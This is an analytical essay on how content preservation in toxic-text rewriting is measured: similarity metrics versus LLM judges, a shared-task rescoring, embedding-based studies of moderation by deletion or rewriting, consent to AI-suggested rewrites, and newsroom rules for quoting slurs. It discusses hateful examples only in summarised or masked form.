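Researchers usually check a metric by asking people to rate the outputs of several rewriting systems and calculating how closely the metric's scores correlate with the ratings. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise together perfectly, 0 means that they are unrelated, and a negative value means that the metric tends to give higher scores to outputs that people rate lower. Similarity scores correlate fairly well with human ratings on such data, but Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025), in *Mind the Style Gap*, suspected that they do so for the wrong reason. If the successful rewrites happen to resemble their originals and the failures don't, a metric can rank them correctly just by measuring resemblance.

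Pauli and colleagues therefore built 500 pairs in which close resemblance doesn't guarantee the same content. Fifty pairs are for making a sentence less toxic, 50 for changing its sentiment, and 100 each for making it more polite, formal, persuasive or catchy. The team made the toxicity and sentiment pairs by hand and used GPT-4o-mini for the rest. For the politeness pairs, the model invented rude email sentences and rewrote each one twice, once very politely and once only slightly more politely. It then planted a mistake in the slightly more polite version by changing or dropping a key detail or adding a short one, while keeping the wording as close as possible.

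Suppose the original is "Your report is late again, so send it by Friday." A very polite version might be "I notice that the report is overdue once more. Would you mind letting me have it by Friday?" A slightly polite version with a mistake might be "Your report is late again, so please send it by Monday." The version with the mistake looks much more like the original, but it gives the wrong deadline.

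Five crowd workers in Britain rated how well the rewrites preserved the content, from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good). The table shows how well several metrics correlated with human ratings. The system outputs column gives the average across five earlier datasets, and the other two columns are for the constructed pairs. BLEURT is a similarity metric trained on human ratings, and QuestEval generates questions and compares the answers it finds in the two texts.

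| Metric | System outputs | Constructed pairs, all | Constructed pairs, detoxification |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.57 | −0.17 | −0.45 |
| LaBSE similarity | 0.62 | 0.01 | −0.13 |
| BERTScore | 0.69 | 0.11 | −0.07 |
| QuestEval | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| BLEURT | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3 70B as judge | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

LaBSE similarity had no detectable correlation with human judgements on the constructed pairs, and neither did BERTScore on the detoxification pairs. BLEU did worse than chance because it tended to prefer the rewrites with mistakes. Pauli and colleagues designed the pairs to expose this weakness, so the results show that similarity scores can fail badly but not how often they fail in ordinary use.

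### Judging content in view of the intended change

Their remedy is to tell the judge which change the rewriter intended. In the version that worked best, a large language model is given the original, the rewrite and the intended change, such as "more polite", with a note that content unrelated to that change should ideally stay the same. The model then rates from 1 to 5 how well the rewrite preserves the meaning, and separately how well it changes the style.

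In the email example, the judge should ignore the added courtesy, because the rewriter intended it, but deduct marks for changing Friday to Monday, which has nothing to do with politeness. A similarity score can't separate the two changes because it counts both as differences between the texts.

When Llama 3 70B judged the constructed pairs in this way, its scores had a correlation of 0.82 with human ratings. The human raters had similar instructions, which probably helped. The model's correlation was lowest on the detoxification pairs, at 0.72, and on ordinary system outputs it did slightly worse than BERTScore. Pauli and colleagues also developed a method that needs less computing power, using models with 3 or 8 billion parameters. The larger model reached 0.57 overall and 0.49 on detoxification, but neither model had any detectable correlation with human ratings on the sentiment pairs.

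It can be hard to decide what detoxification is meant to change. Pauli and colleagues told raters that a rewrite should not drop, invent or misrepresent information "except where necessary to achieve the requested change". This works well for "Your damn report is late", where only "damn" has to be removed. But nobody can make "People from that valley are born thieves" less toxic without removing the accusation, so a rater who applies the exception strictly could give full marks to "People live in that valley". Avoiding this requires someone to ask first whether the sentence can be made polite at all, as the ParaDetox workers did when they refused a sentence.

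### Twenty systems in nine languages

*Evaluating Text Style Transfer* tested metrics on the outputs of 20 systems from the 2024 competition. The systems rewrote toxic sentences selected by the organisers, 100 in each of nine languages, which produced 16,600 pairs of originals and rewrites. For each pair, native speakers judged whether the rewrite preserved the meaning (yes or no), rated its fluency, and said which text was more toxic.

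The study compared three LaBSE scores for content. The first measured the output's similarity to the toxic input, the second its similarity to a human rewrite, and the third was the weighted mixture of the two that the 2025 competition used. Similarity to the toxic input correlated best with the annotators' judgements in Amharic, Arabic, Chinese, German and Hindi, although the researchers had expected the mixture to do best. Even chrF, which only counts shared runs of characters, did surprisingly well in Arabic, German and Ukrainian. The study still recommends xCOMET, which uses the input, the output and the human rewrite together, because its results were strong in all nine languages.

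The newer metrics had a clearer advantage when the study combined politeness, meaning and fluency into a joint score. The old formula correlated least with human judgement in every language, partly because it used chrF to measure fluency. A new formula with xCOMET, the mixture and a revised toxicity score did best in five languages. In the other four, the joint score did slightly better without a separate measure of similarity.

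The study also tested six language models as judges, including GPT-4.1-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B. The LaBSE mixture beat all six on meaning in Amharic, Arabic, Chinese, German, Hindi and Ukrainian. The models did better on fluency and toxicity. All six date from 2024 or 2025, and newer models might do better on meaning too.

Training a model on human annotations helped it judge meaning. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, which is much smaller than most of the other models, on annotations for 14 of the systems and tested it on the remaining six. It was the best or nearly the best judge in every language except Spanish and Ukrainian.

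### Why both studies can be right

The two studies used different data, so their results may not conflict, even though LaBSE similarity is useless in one and beats large language models in the other. Suppose two competition systems rewrite the email about the late report. One only adds "please" and gets a similarity of 0.95, while the other produces "Reports are important to our team" and gets 0.60. People will say that only the first keeps the meaning, which matches the similarity scores.

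In the constructed pairs, the version with the wrong deadline might get 0.95 and the very polite version with the right one 0.75. The similarity score now ranks them in the wrong order, although it still measures the same thing. Pauli and colleagues also told their raters to ignore the intended change of style. The native speakers in the nine-language study only had to say whether the meaning was preserved, and a rewrite that barely changes a toxic sentence easily passes that test. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* suggests that its annotators may have favoured outputs close to the source and penalised good paraphrases with different wording.

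Similarity scores may have done well in the nine-language study because resemblance was a good clue to the kinds of mistakes that the 20 systems made. This is likelier than the study's own explanation, which is that content preservation is a clear matching problem and embeddings are good at matching. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the constructed pairs, in which the wrong text is often the closer match.

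That clue becomes less useful as systems improve, because weak systems often damage a sentence visibly, while a strong one can reword the whole sentence fluently and still change a single claim, as in the constructed pairs. Anyone choosing a metric should therefore test it on rewrites from the system they plan to use, including some fluent ones with mistakes.

The choice of data also affected which toxicity measure did better. On the Russian part of the nine-language data, most of the AI judges did better than the revised toxicity score, but on an older set of Russian rewrites from 15 other systems, the revised score did better than both AI judges the researchers tried.

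### When an AI judge reorders the ranking

After the 2025 competition, the organisers rescored all the entries with an AI judge. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on human annotations from the previous year and used it in place of the LaBSE mixture and the toxicity classifier. According to *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025*, the GemDetox system had come first on the automatic scores, both in the nine languages with human-written training pairs and in the six without. With the AI judge's scores, it came third in both groups, behind the human rewrites and one other team.

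GemDetox lost by small margins. In the six languages without training pairs, it scored 0.720 and the team above it scored 0.722. In the other nine, a different team beat it by 0.812 to 0.798. GemDetox still had the highest average score across all 15 languages, at 0.767.

GemDetox may have lost ground because its developers had optimized it for the old score. For each sentence, the system produced three candidates and kept the one with the highest automatic score, which depended partly on resemblance to a human rewrite. Choosing candidates this way gives a system an advantage only while the competition uses that score.

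In French, the AI judge gave GemDetox a joint score of 0.889 and the human rewrites 0.724. An experienced annotator with a doctorate in computational linguistics wrote those human rewrites, according to *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025* (Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues, 2025). GemDetox may really have done better, but the judge may also give higher scores to the kind of text that language models write. The joint score includes fluency and politeness, so it can't show which version better preserved the meaning.

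### The right winner for the wrong sentences

Park also tested AI judges on the same 60 sentences that 31 people had judged. Park gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each pair of rewrites in both orders and recorded a tie if a judge's choice changed with the order. Like the people, both models chose free rewriting over local editing more often. GPT-4o chose it for 42 sentences and GPT-4o-mini for 46, compared with 39 for the people.

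The judge models' preference for local editing barely differed between strong and mild sentences, while people's differed widely. Excluding ties, people's preference for local editing was 48 percentage points higher on strong sentences than on mild ones. The gap was 2 points for GPT-4o and 3 points in the opposite direction for GPT-4o-mini.

They also did poorly on individual sentences. Where both the people and the AI judge had a clear preference, GPT-4o agreed with people 67 per cent of the time and GPT-4o-mini 69 per cent. A judge that always chose free rewriting, without reading anything, would have matched people on 39 of the 54 sentences with a clear winner, or 72 per cent. Park used Cohen's kappa to correct for this sort of lucky agreement:

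κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. GPT-4o scored 0.07 and GPT-4o-mini scored −0.12. Both models correctly identified which method people preferred overall, but neither could reliably identify which method each sentence needed.

A formula that combines politeness and similarity has the further problem that its weights can decide the winner. Park scored 30 of the pairs with

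Q = λ × (reduction in toxicity) + (1 − λ) × similarity,

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1. Local editing won 26 of the 30 pairs when only similarity counted (λ = 0), 13 when λ was 0.4, and 7 when only toxicity counted (λ = 1). None of these weights is the correct one. Park recommends reporting separately whether a rewrite removes enough of the harm and whether it keeps the meaning.

In Park's questionnaire, annotators rated how well the version they chose kept the meaning, but they didn't rate the version they rejected. We therefore can't tell from their answers how often they gave up some meaning for more politeness.

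### What "Do these mean the same?" can measure

Researchers test all of these metrics and judges by comparing them with human answers. For ParaDetox and the competition datasets, the standard question was "Do these sentences mean the same?" If meaning includes expressive content, the answer for a successful detoxification should nearly always be no, because the rewriter has deliberately removed contempt or anger. Annotators often answer yes, so they must already be ignoring some of the attitude, but the question doesn't specify how much to ignore.

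The French rewrites show how much this matters. Dementieva and colleagues had a language model, Qwen2.5-72B, grade all 600 of them on a five-step scale:

| Grade | Share of rewrites |
|---|---|
| Same content | 10.8% |
| Slight change in tone | 61.6% |
| Reduced emotional intensity | 24.3% |
| Content not fully preserved | 3.0% |
| Content not preserved | 0.3% |

The instructions allow an annotator to count tone as part of the meaning, in which case 11 per cent of these rewrites keep the meaning, or to ignore tone and intensity, in which case 97 per cent do. The figures also overstate how well French detoxification preserves meaning in general, because another model had first removed sentences it classified as impossible to make polite, including about half of the most toxic ones from one source.

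Even the five-step scale ranks different kinds of loss in a single order, so a rewrite that both reduces the anger and drops an accusation gets only one grade. The scale also ranks a loss of intensity as less serious than any loss of content. That suits a heating engineer, who mainly needs to know what is wrong, better than a worried friend, who may need to know how upset the writer is.

A scale is even less informative when it doesn't name what was lost. In *AEGIS*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to grade meaning from 1 ("almost completely changed") to 5 ("almost fully preserved"), separately from toxicity. A grade of 3 means that "some" of the meaning is left, but a reader can't tell whether that includes the accusation.

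Examples in the prompt often teach AI judges which losses to overlook. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* gave its judges two examples. The first treats "Why do you behave like an asshole?" and "Why do you act so bad?" as having the same meaning, which teaches the judge to accept the loss of most of the contempt. The second treats "This political party is a gang of idiots" and "They just don't know their stuff" as having different meanings. The prompt doesn't explain why. The reason could be that the paraphrase no longer mentions the party, that it replaces stupidity with ignorance, or that its tone is milder.

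### Stronger tests

A better test would show what has changed. The most developed option is to check whether the original and the rewrite each entail the other. *Don't lose the message while paraphrasing* (2023) used a measure of this kind, the Mutual Implication Score, to evaluate systems that make informal text formal. In an earlier comparison, the score's correlation with human ratings of formality rewrites was between 0.62 and 0.77, depending on the dataset. The 2023 paper also checked whether important details from the original, such as names, appeared in the rewrite, because a general score can fail to reflect a missing detail.

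Entailment works less well for threats, commands and questions, which aren't simply true or false. One workaround is to turn them into reports first. "Pay up or I'll burn your shop down" becomes "The speaker threatened to burn down the shop". A polite request for payment doesn't entail that report.

Another option is to answer the same questions from each version. QuestEval does this automatically, but in tests by Pauli and colleagues its scores had a correlation of only 0.23 with human judgements on the detoxification pairs. Its questions are about facts in general, whereas a test of detoxification could ask what a reader of the message needs to know, such as who the speaker is criticising, for what, and what the speaker wants to happen. One person could answer from the original and another from the polite version, each without seeing the other text, so that the second person couldn't fill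 gaps in the polite version with what they remember of the original. Some questions should also come from the polite version, to catch claims the rewriter added.

Separate checks for the target, claim, speech act and attitude would cover what entailment leaves out. Researchers have tried some of these checks. For the Hebrew data in the 2025 competition, annotators correcting a model's rewrites had to watch for over-softening, missing content, new information and imprecise synonyms. Wang, Liu and colleagues used a classifier to check the tone of their Chinese rewrites. Neither project scored all four parts separately.

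The writer, the person criticised and the recipient could also judge the rewrite. Crowd workers can say what a sentence normally means, but the writer knows whether "idiots" seriously accused people of stupidity or just expressed annoyance. The person criticised can say what they think the polite version accuses them of, and the recipient can say what they would do about it. Their answers would need some care, because writers may like a version that makes them sound reasonable, and bigots may deny what they meant. Many toxic posts are also anonymous, so the original writer may be impossible to find.

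The table applies these tests to the pair about the political party, assuming that a reader sees each sentence on its own.

| Test | Result for "They just don't know their stuff" | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment in both directions | Follows roughly from the original if "they" are the party, but not the reverse, since ignorant people needn't be stupid | Tried for formality |
| Important details | The political party is missing | Tried for formality |
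| Questions answered from each version | "Who is the speaker criticising?" has no answer, and "Could they improve by studying?" now gets a yes | Tried with automatic questions; separate readers are a proposal |
| Target | Lost | Proposal as a separate score |
| Claim | Weakened from stupidity to ignorance | Proposal as a separate score |
| Speech act | Still a criticism, but barely an insult | Proposal as a separate score |
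| Attitude | Contempt reduced to mild scorn | Tried with tone classifiers |
| Judgement by the people concerned | The writer might reject it as too weak, and a party member might not realise that it refers to the party | Proposal |

By the same checks, "Why do you act so bad?" is a better rewrite of its original because it still addresses the same person, presupposes that they behave badly and demands an explanation. It mainly loses the contempt. The checks can also help improve the sentence about the party. "This political party is full of incompetent people" restores the target and most of the claim, though it is still harsh. A rewriter who wants something gentler can then see which part of the meaning they would have to give up.

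## Does rewriting keep more of a public debate than deleting?

A polite paraphrase that loses some meaning may still be better than deletion, which is how platforms usually deal with abusive posts. If someone calls a new tax "f\*cking theft", a rewriter can remove the swear word and keep the accusation, but deleting the post removes both.

*What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (2025) argues that current moderation is a blunt instrument that destroys individual posts that could be salvaged. Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2024), in *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, extend the argument to a whole debate. Suppose people discuss the police more angrily than school budgets. Deleting every toxic post then removes more of the debate about the police, even if everyone agrees on what is toxic and the classifier makes no mistakes. Hiding abuse may not teach people to write differently either. *Filtering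 Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two randomised trials with 200,000 users of the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, in which filtering did not change how users behaved.

### Tweets as a cloud of points

Habibi and colleagues took 5 million political tweets posted between 2014 and early 2022 by a representative sample of American Twitter users. They used BERTweet, a language model trained on tweets, to turn each tweet into 768 numbers. These numbers serve as coordinates, so the tweets form a cloud of points in which similar tweets are close together. The researchers then simulated stricter moderation by deleting or rewriting toxic tweets, and measured how much the cloud changed.

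Their measure is the Bhattacharyya distance, which depends on how much two distributions overlap. The overlap is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common, and the distance is minus its natural logarithm. If both clouds are bell-shaped in every direction, the distance is

D = ⅛ (μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₂) + ½ ln [det Σ / √(det Σ₁ × det Σ₂)].

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the centres of the clouds before and after moderation. The matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂ describe how widely the points spread in each direction, and Σ is their average. The first term grows as the centre moves, and the second grows as the spread changes. The determinant, det, reduces each matrix to one number that is larger for a wider cloud.

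The formula is easier to follow in one dimension. Suppose moderation leaves the average opinion unchanged but cuts the variance from 4 to 1. The first term is then 0. The average variance is 2.5 and √(4 × 1) is 2, so the distance is ½ ln(2.5 / 2), or about 0.11.

Habibi and colleagues' paper gives the distance formula twice without the logarithm. *Information Mandala* (2020), which derives the distance for two bell-shaped distributions, and *Theoretical Analysis for the CommSense Measurement System* (2025) both include it. Without the logarithm, two identical clouds would be 0.5 apart, but Habibi and colleagues say the distance is zero, so the omission is probably a misprint. If the calculations also left out the logarithm, the order of the results would hardly change, but the ratios between them would be unreliable.

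### What deletion removes

Deleting tweets at random had no effect on the cloud. Deleting those with a toxicity score above 0.8, about 3 per cent of the sample, produced a distance of about 0.7. For comparison, Habibi and colleagues sorted the tweets into 67 topics and deleted a few topics at random, repeating the draw 25 times. Deleting four topics also produced a distance of about 0.7, but removed 6 per cent of the tweets. Deleting the toxic tweets produced about a fifth of the approximate maximum distance, which they estimated by deleting the same number of tweets from the outer edge of the cloud.

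These figures are better for comparing methods of moderation than for judging how much of the debate is lost, because the formula exaggerates the difference between the clouds. It uses only the centre and spread of each cloud and assumes a bell shape. A distance of 0.7 implies an overlap of about 50 per cent, but 97 per cent of the tweets are in both clouds, and deleting the other 3 per cent can't reduce the true overlap below √0.97, or about 98 per cent.

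About 96 per cent of the increase in distance came from a narrower spread, and only 4 per cent from a shift in the centre. The narrowing suggests that toxic tweets tend to be unusual. Habibi and colleagues see the narrowing as a loss of plurality in debate, because unusual tweets may express positions that few people state online. But the tweets may be unusual only in their wording.

To separate the two explanations, the researchers replaced every toxic tweet with a polite version and then deleted the polite versions. This still changed the cloud of embeddings considerably, so deletion seems to remove more than swearing. They got almost the same result by subtracting a "toxicity dimension" from the original embeddings. However, they had calculated that dimension by comparing toxic tweets with their polite versions. If the rewriter had softened accusations as well as insults, the subtraction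 would have removed some of the accusation too.

### What rewriting keeps

Habibi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite each tweet with a toxicity score above 0.5. Rewriting lowered the tweets' average toxicity from 0.71 to 0.26, and the rewrites had an average embedding similarity of 0.97 to the originals. Replacing the toxic tweets with the rewrites changed the cloud less than deleting the tweets did.

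Rewriting had a larger advantage over deleting when moderation also covered less toxic tweets. Habibi and colleagues explain that the most toxic tweets often contain only insults, so rewriting them changes the cloud about as much as deleting them. This fits with ParaDetox, where workers refused to rewrite strings of obscenities.

The advantage also depended on the topic. For each topic, the researchers divided the distance after deletion by the distance after rewriting, so a result of 3 would mean that rewriting changed the cloud a third as much as deletion did. Rewriting had little advantage for topics with many toxic tweets and a vocabulary closely tied to the toxicity. Among the 20 most common topics, rewriting distorted tweets about racism and the police most and hardly affected those about education and voting. Racism was also among the topics that lost the most tweets to deletion, so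 rewriting helped least in some of the debates that deletion damages most.

A rewritten tweet contributes little to a debate if nobody reads it. Habibi and colleagues trained models to predict likes and retweets. The models predicted slightly more of both for the polite versions than the originals had received. No one posted the polite versions, so their real popularity is unknown.

### Reading the rewritten tweets

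The paper prints five tweets with their polite versions, and these are more informative than the averages.

| Original | Polite version | What happened to the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A curse on the "so-called Americans" who voted for something "racist" and "hateful" | "I strongly disagree with you" | The charge of racism remains, and the curse becomes disagreement |
| Obscene abuse of the Mexican government for ruining a beautiful country | The government is "making poor choices" and ruining a beautiful country | The main accusation remains, and hatred becomes dislike |
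| An accusation that the Prophet Muhammad was a paedophile, a rapist and a murderer | He "has been described in various ways, including controversial ones" | All three accusations disappear |
| Sarcastic thanks to the Auschwitz museum for its "hospitality" to Jews, followed by a curse on Jews | The same thanks, followed by "I have strong feelings about this topic" | The mockery remains, and the curse disappears |
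| A proposal to put gay people, black people, Mexicans and "uneducated" women on an island | The same proposal, with "LGBTQ+ individuals" and without "uneducated" | The proposal remains, in more respectful words |

The first two rewrites support paraphrasing. A reader still learns that one writer considers a vote racist and that another blames a government for ruining the country, and deleting the original text would have removed both opinions.

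In the third tweet, the writer accused Muhammad of specific crimes. The polite version says only that people have described him in different ways, which both the writer and a devout Muslim could agree with. It keeps the hashtag "#Cult", so it is still hostile to Islam but no longer gives the reason. A platform may have good reasons not to publish the accusation, but deleting the tweet would at least not have put a different opinion under the writer's name.

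The fourth rewrite is arguably worse than the original. It still mocks the victims of Auschwitz, and the model even corrected a grammatical mistake in the sarcastic thanks. The model removed only the curse, which had made the writer's hatred of Jews explicit, so a filter that looks for abusive words would be less likely to catch the new version.

GPT-4o-mini had instructions to make each tweet less toxic with minimal changes, while preserving its "wording, content, style, and tone." Nobody can do all of that when the tweet makes an accusation that is offensive in itself, and the model didn't have the option to refuse that the ParaDetox workers had. Five examples are too few to show how often the rewrites lose meaning in this way.

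### Why the measure can miss a changed opinion

Embeddings often reflect a text's topic more than the view it expresses, so the tweet about Muhammad and its polite version may be close together in the cloud because they share a subject and three hashtags. Habibi and colleagues themselves note that features common to most texts strongly shape these embedding spaces, so an average similarity of 0.97 is weaker evidence of similar meaning than it seems.

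Another problem is that the Bhattacharyya distance compares whole clouds, not individual tweets. If a platform shuffled all 5 million tweets among their authors, supporters of gun control might appear to oppose it, but the distance would be zero because the cloud would contain the same points. Rewriting can also make people appear to hold opinions they don't, without changing the cloud much.

Habibi and colleagues reject topic counts as a measure because a moderator could delete one side of every debate without changing the share of each topic. Their own measure can detect this loss, but only to the extent that the embeddings separate the two sides. It also gives a bland rewrite that stays on the subject a higher score than deletion, even if the rewrite removes the author's opinion.

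Habibi and colleagues concede much of this. They call the distance a heuristic that can show that a collection's meaning has changed, but not where or why. They also say that rewriting reduces the conflict between civility and plurality without resolving it, and that it may alter a post's tone or make it less specific. Platforms would need safeguards against changes of meaning, and users may find the rewrites intrusive or manipulative. The researchers consider rewriting unsuitable for some posts, such as defamation and direct threats.

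### Suggestions that people can refuse

In support of rewriting, Habibi and colleagues cite *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023). In October 2022, its experiment paired Americans who disagreed about gun regulation to chat online. In some chats, one person received suggestions from GPT-3, an early large language model. GPT-3 interrupted every other turn, whatever the message's tone, and offered three alternatives. One restated the partner's point, one acknowledged the partner's view as legitimate, and one made the message more polite. The writer could send any of these, edit the message or send the original.

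Argyle and colleagues report that the 1,574 participants received 2,742 suggestions and accepted 1,798, or two-thirds, of them. However, the analysis of tone covers "all 899" messages that participants replaced, which is exactly half the number accepted, and the article doesn't explain the difference.

The partners of people who received at least one suggestion rated the conversation 4 percentage points higher for feeling understood and respected. Their willingness to respect political opponents rose by 2.5 points, and by about 6 in chats long enough for all four planned rounds of suggestions, which included fewer than half of the participants. The people who received the suggestions didn't rate the conversation significantly higher, though they also became more willing to respect opponents. The assistant had no detectable effect on anyone's views about guns, and Argyle and colleagues found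 no lasting benefits after nearly three months. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) invited Reddit users who had posted toxic comments to talk with chatbots, and also found no significant change in toxic behaviour over the following month.

Argyle and colleagues compared the topics of the rewritten messages with those of the originals and found no significant difference. As with the tweets, this doesn't show that each rewritten message made the same claim as its original. But the writers saw both versions and chose which to send, so if a rewrite weakened a claim, its writer was still willing to make it.

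People are less willing to change their wording in ordinary use. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2022) reports a randomised trial with 219,052 Twitter users in 2021. When they were about to send an offensive reply, half of them saw a prompt that asked them to reconsider but didn't suggest new wording. They sent 69 per cent of these replies unchanged, revised 22 per cent and cancelled 9 per cent. In a sample of 100 revised replies, only 37 were less offensive than before, and three were more offensive. People who saw the prompts still sent about 6 per cent fewer offensive replies than those who didn't, with no significant change in their total number of replies.

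Nextdoor had a similar prompt, and in 2023 it added rewrites generated by AI. The company said in *Neighbors can use generative AI for a kinder and more engaging community* (2023) that users could review and edit a suggested post before publishing it. According to its *Transparency Report 2023* (2024), 26 per cent of people who saw an AI rewrite of their comment adopted it. The prompts, with or without AI, reduced content that broke the rules by 15 per cent. But 36 per cent of people who saw either kind of prompt edited or withheld their comment, the same as in 2022, before Nextdoor added AI. The rewrites may have changed how people edited their comments more than how many people did so. Nextdoor (2026) reported that it still used the AI prompts but gave no newer adoption rate.

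Only 0.16 per cent of people who saw Nextdoor's AI prompt sent feedback about problems such as a changed meaning, but others may have ignored suggestions they disliked without reporting them. *DeMod* (2024) describes tests of another tool in which participants were asked directly. Over 65 per cent gave its modified posts 4 or 5 out of 5 for keeping the original meaning, but seven people, or 20 per cent, were unwilling to accept them. Some complained that the tool had turned criticism into a neutral or even positive opinion. A few wanted to see the original next to the new version to check what had changed.

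### Accepted and imposed rewrites

In the tweet study by Habibi and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini rewrote tweets without asking the people who had written them. The experiment on gun regulation suggests that people may benefit from rewrites they can refuse, but not that a platform can rewrite posts without permission and still correctly represent the people who wrote them.

A rewrite is more reliable when the original author must approve it, because they know what they meant and can reject a version that turns an accusation into a vague remark. If they accept a weaker claim, the debate still loses the stronger one, but the author has changed their own statement, so readers aren't misled about what the author was willing to say in public.

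An author's consent is good evidence that a rewrite is faithful only if the author sees both versions and is free to keep the original. An author who must choose between a bland rewrite and deletion may accept the rewrite just to stay in the discussion. A platform could reasonably refuse to publish a threat in any form, but it should then say that it removed the post rather than publish a polite message in the author's name.

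Readers can also ask for rewrites. *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* describes a browser extension that lets people soften posts they would otherwise avoid. The post's author hasn't agreed to the change, but only that reader sees it. *HateBuffer* (2025) softens hate speech for the moderators who review it, and raises the question of who counts as the modified text's author. Both uses are easier to defend than replacing a post for everyone, as long as readers and moderators know the wording isn't the author's and can check the original before replying or punishing anyone.

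## What is lost when hate speech is paraphrased instead of quoted?

Reporters, judges and teachers who tell others about hate speech have to decide how much of the wording to pass on. Their choice depends on the difference between use and mention. Someone who says "A Boche has moved in upstairs" uses the slur to talk about a German, and softening the sentence would remove the speaker's own contempt. Someone who remarks that "Boche" has five letters only mentions the word, and so does a witness who testifies that the caretaker shouted it. Softening the testimony would remove evidence of the caretaker's contempt.

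Hateful claims made in ordinary words are fairly easy to paraphrase. "He said that people from that valley are born thieves" conveys the whole accusation without endorsing it. Slurs are harder to paraphrase politely, because the choice of word is often what made the remark worth reporting.

### One attack, four reports

In July 2020 a car mounted a pavement in Bristol and hit a young Black hospital worker. Witnesses said two men jumped out and shouted racial abuse at him. Ofcom's *Points West* (2021), a ruling by Britain's broadcasting regulator, describes how the BBC covered the attack. An early-afternoon report said the people in the car had racially abused him. That evening, a reporter said the slur in full. After viewers complained, The Independent quoted the reporter's sentence but printed the slur as "n\*\*\*\*\*". BBC News' *BBC apologises over racial slur used in news report* uses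 "racial slur" in the headline and "the N-word" in the text.

| Wording | Which word? | How severe? | Aimed at whom? | Is the reporter's judgement fair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The slur in full | Clear, including the spelling | Readers can judge | Black people | Readers can judge |
| "n\*\*\*\*\*" | Clear to readers who know the word | Those readers can judge | Black people, to those readers | Those readers can judge |
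| "The N-word" | Clear to most readers, except for the ending | Roughly clear | Black people, to most readers | Most readers can judge |
| "Racial abuse" | Unknown | Unknown | The victim, whose race the reader must learn elsewhere | Readers have to trust the reporter |

A slur's ending can affect its meaning. Kennedy and Volokh (2020), in *Quoting Epithets in the Classroom and Beyond*, cite a homicide case in which a friend of the dead man testified that he used the form ending in "-a" for his friends and considered the form ending in "-er" racist. "The N-word" covers both. The Independent's five asterisks fit only the "-er" form, but readers have to count them to tell.

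A description such as "racial abuse" or "a racist remark" also gives the reporter's verdict without the evidence for it. Kennedy and Volokh found an extreme case at Smith College, where a student newspaper published a transcript of a panel on free speech and replaced the word "crazy" with "[ableist slur]". Someone who read only the transcript would probably imagine a much worse word, and couldn't tell that many people would disagree with the label.

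None of the reports from Bristol replaced the slur with its neutral counterpart by saying that the men had called their victim Black. That would have hidden the abuse, which even the vaguest description conveys.

### Rules in newsrooms

*Why we quoted the president's vulgarity* (Daniszewski, 2018) explains when journalists at the Associated Press, an American news agency, may print an obscenity or a slur. They may do so only in a direct quotation and for a compelling reason. They must first look for a way to convey what the person said without using the word. If they print it, they must warn other editors at the top of the story.

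In January 2018, President Trump referred to "shithole" countries while discussing immigration policy with lawmakers from both parties, and people asked whether the remark was discriminatory. AP would have answered that question for readers by calling it "a racist remark." Readers told only of "a vulgar remark" would have had no reason to ask it. AP's editors therefore decided to print the word, though they used it sparingly in the short summaries that many sites publish automatically.

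AP can also indicate an obscenity without printing it in full. Poynter (2016) reports that if a story needs to make clear which obscenity was used, AP prints the initial letter followed by hyphens. According to Writing Explained's *AP Style Obscenities, Profanities, Vulgarities*, editors can also replace the word with "(vulgarity)" or "(obscenity)". Most readers can identify the word from its initial but learn only its type from "(vulgarity)".

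AP's reasons are partly commercial. It told Poynter (2014) that most of its subscribers still wanted certain obscenities obscured, and that gratuitous ones degraded its work. The same article quotes a language blog at The Economist, which argued that reporting a slur does not repeat the damage, just as publishing a photograph of an injury does not repeat the injury. The Bristol case counts against that comparison, because the BBC's report showed the victim's injuries and repeated the slur, but the complaints Ofcom describes are about the slur.

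The BBC received more than 18,000 complaints after a reporter quoted a racist slur in full. It first defended the broadcast, saying that the victim's family had wanted the racist language reported in full and that senior editors had independently considered the word justified. Five days later the director-general told staff that the BBC had made a mistake. Ofcom agreed that the word showed the racist nature of the attack and why the police were treating it as a possible hate crime. But it decided that the context didn't justify the offence, because viewers were unlikely to expect the full word despite the warnings, the reporter was white, and the BBC had recorded the item in advance. The report hadn't mentioned the family's wishes, and Ofcom doubted that mentioning them would have been enough. It took no further action because the BBC had already apologised and tightened its rules.

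Ofcom prints the slur in full in its ruling, under a policy of describing broadcast content completely. Someone reading a ruling on whether a word was too offensive to broadcast needs to know exactly what the word was. But a viewer of the evening news could have learned nearly as much from "the N-word", which many of the complainants asked for. The viewer would have learned much less from "racial abuse".

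BBC (2021) guidance requires "exceptional editorial reasons" for using the strongest racist terms, and a later version requires approval from a divisional director or their delegate. RTÉ's *BBC breached editorial standards with BAFTA slur broadcast* (2026) reports that the BBC's delayed coverage of a film awards ceremony in February 2026 still included a racial slur, shouted by a campaigner who has Tourette's syndrome. The BBC's complaints unit found that the broadcast had "no editorial justification", though the breach was unintentional. Quoting the slur exactly without mentioning the man's condition would mislead readers into taking an involuntary shout for an insult.

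### What audiences make of the missing word

Ofcom's *Public attitudes towards offensive language on television, radio and video-on-demand* (2026) combined a survey of 4,289 British adults with focus groups and interviews. Participants found swearing more acceptable than discriminatory language, and judged offensive content by what the broadcaster had shown, how it was shown, who was speaking and why. A viewer who hears only that someone shouted "racial abuse" can't judge what was said, because the words are missing. Surveys show what audiences accept more clearly than what they understand, and a survey about acceptability doesn't show which word that viewer will imagine.

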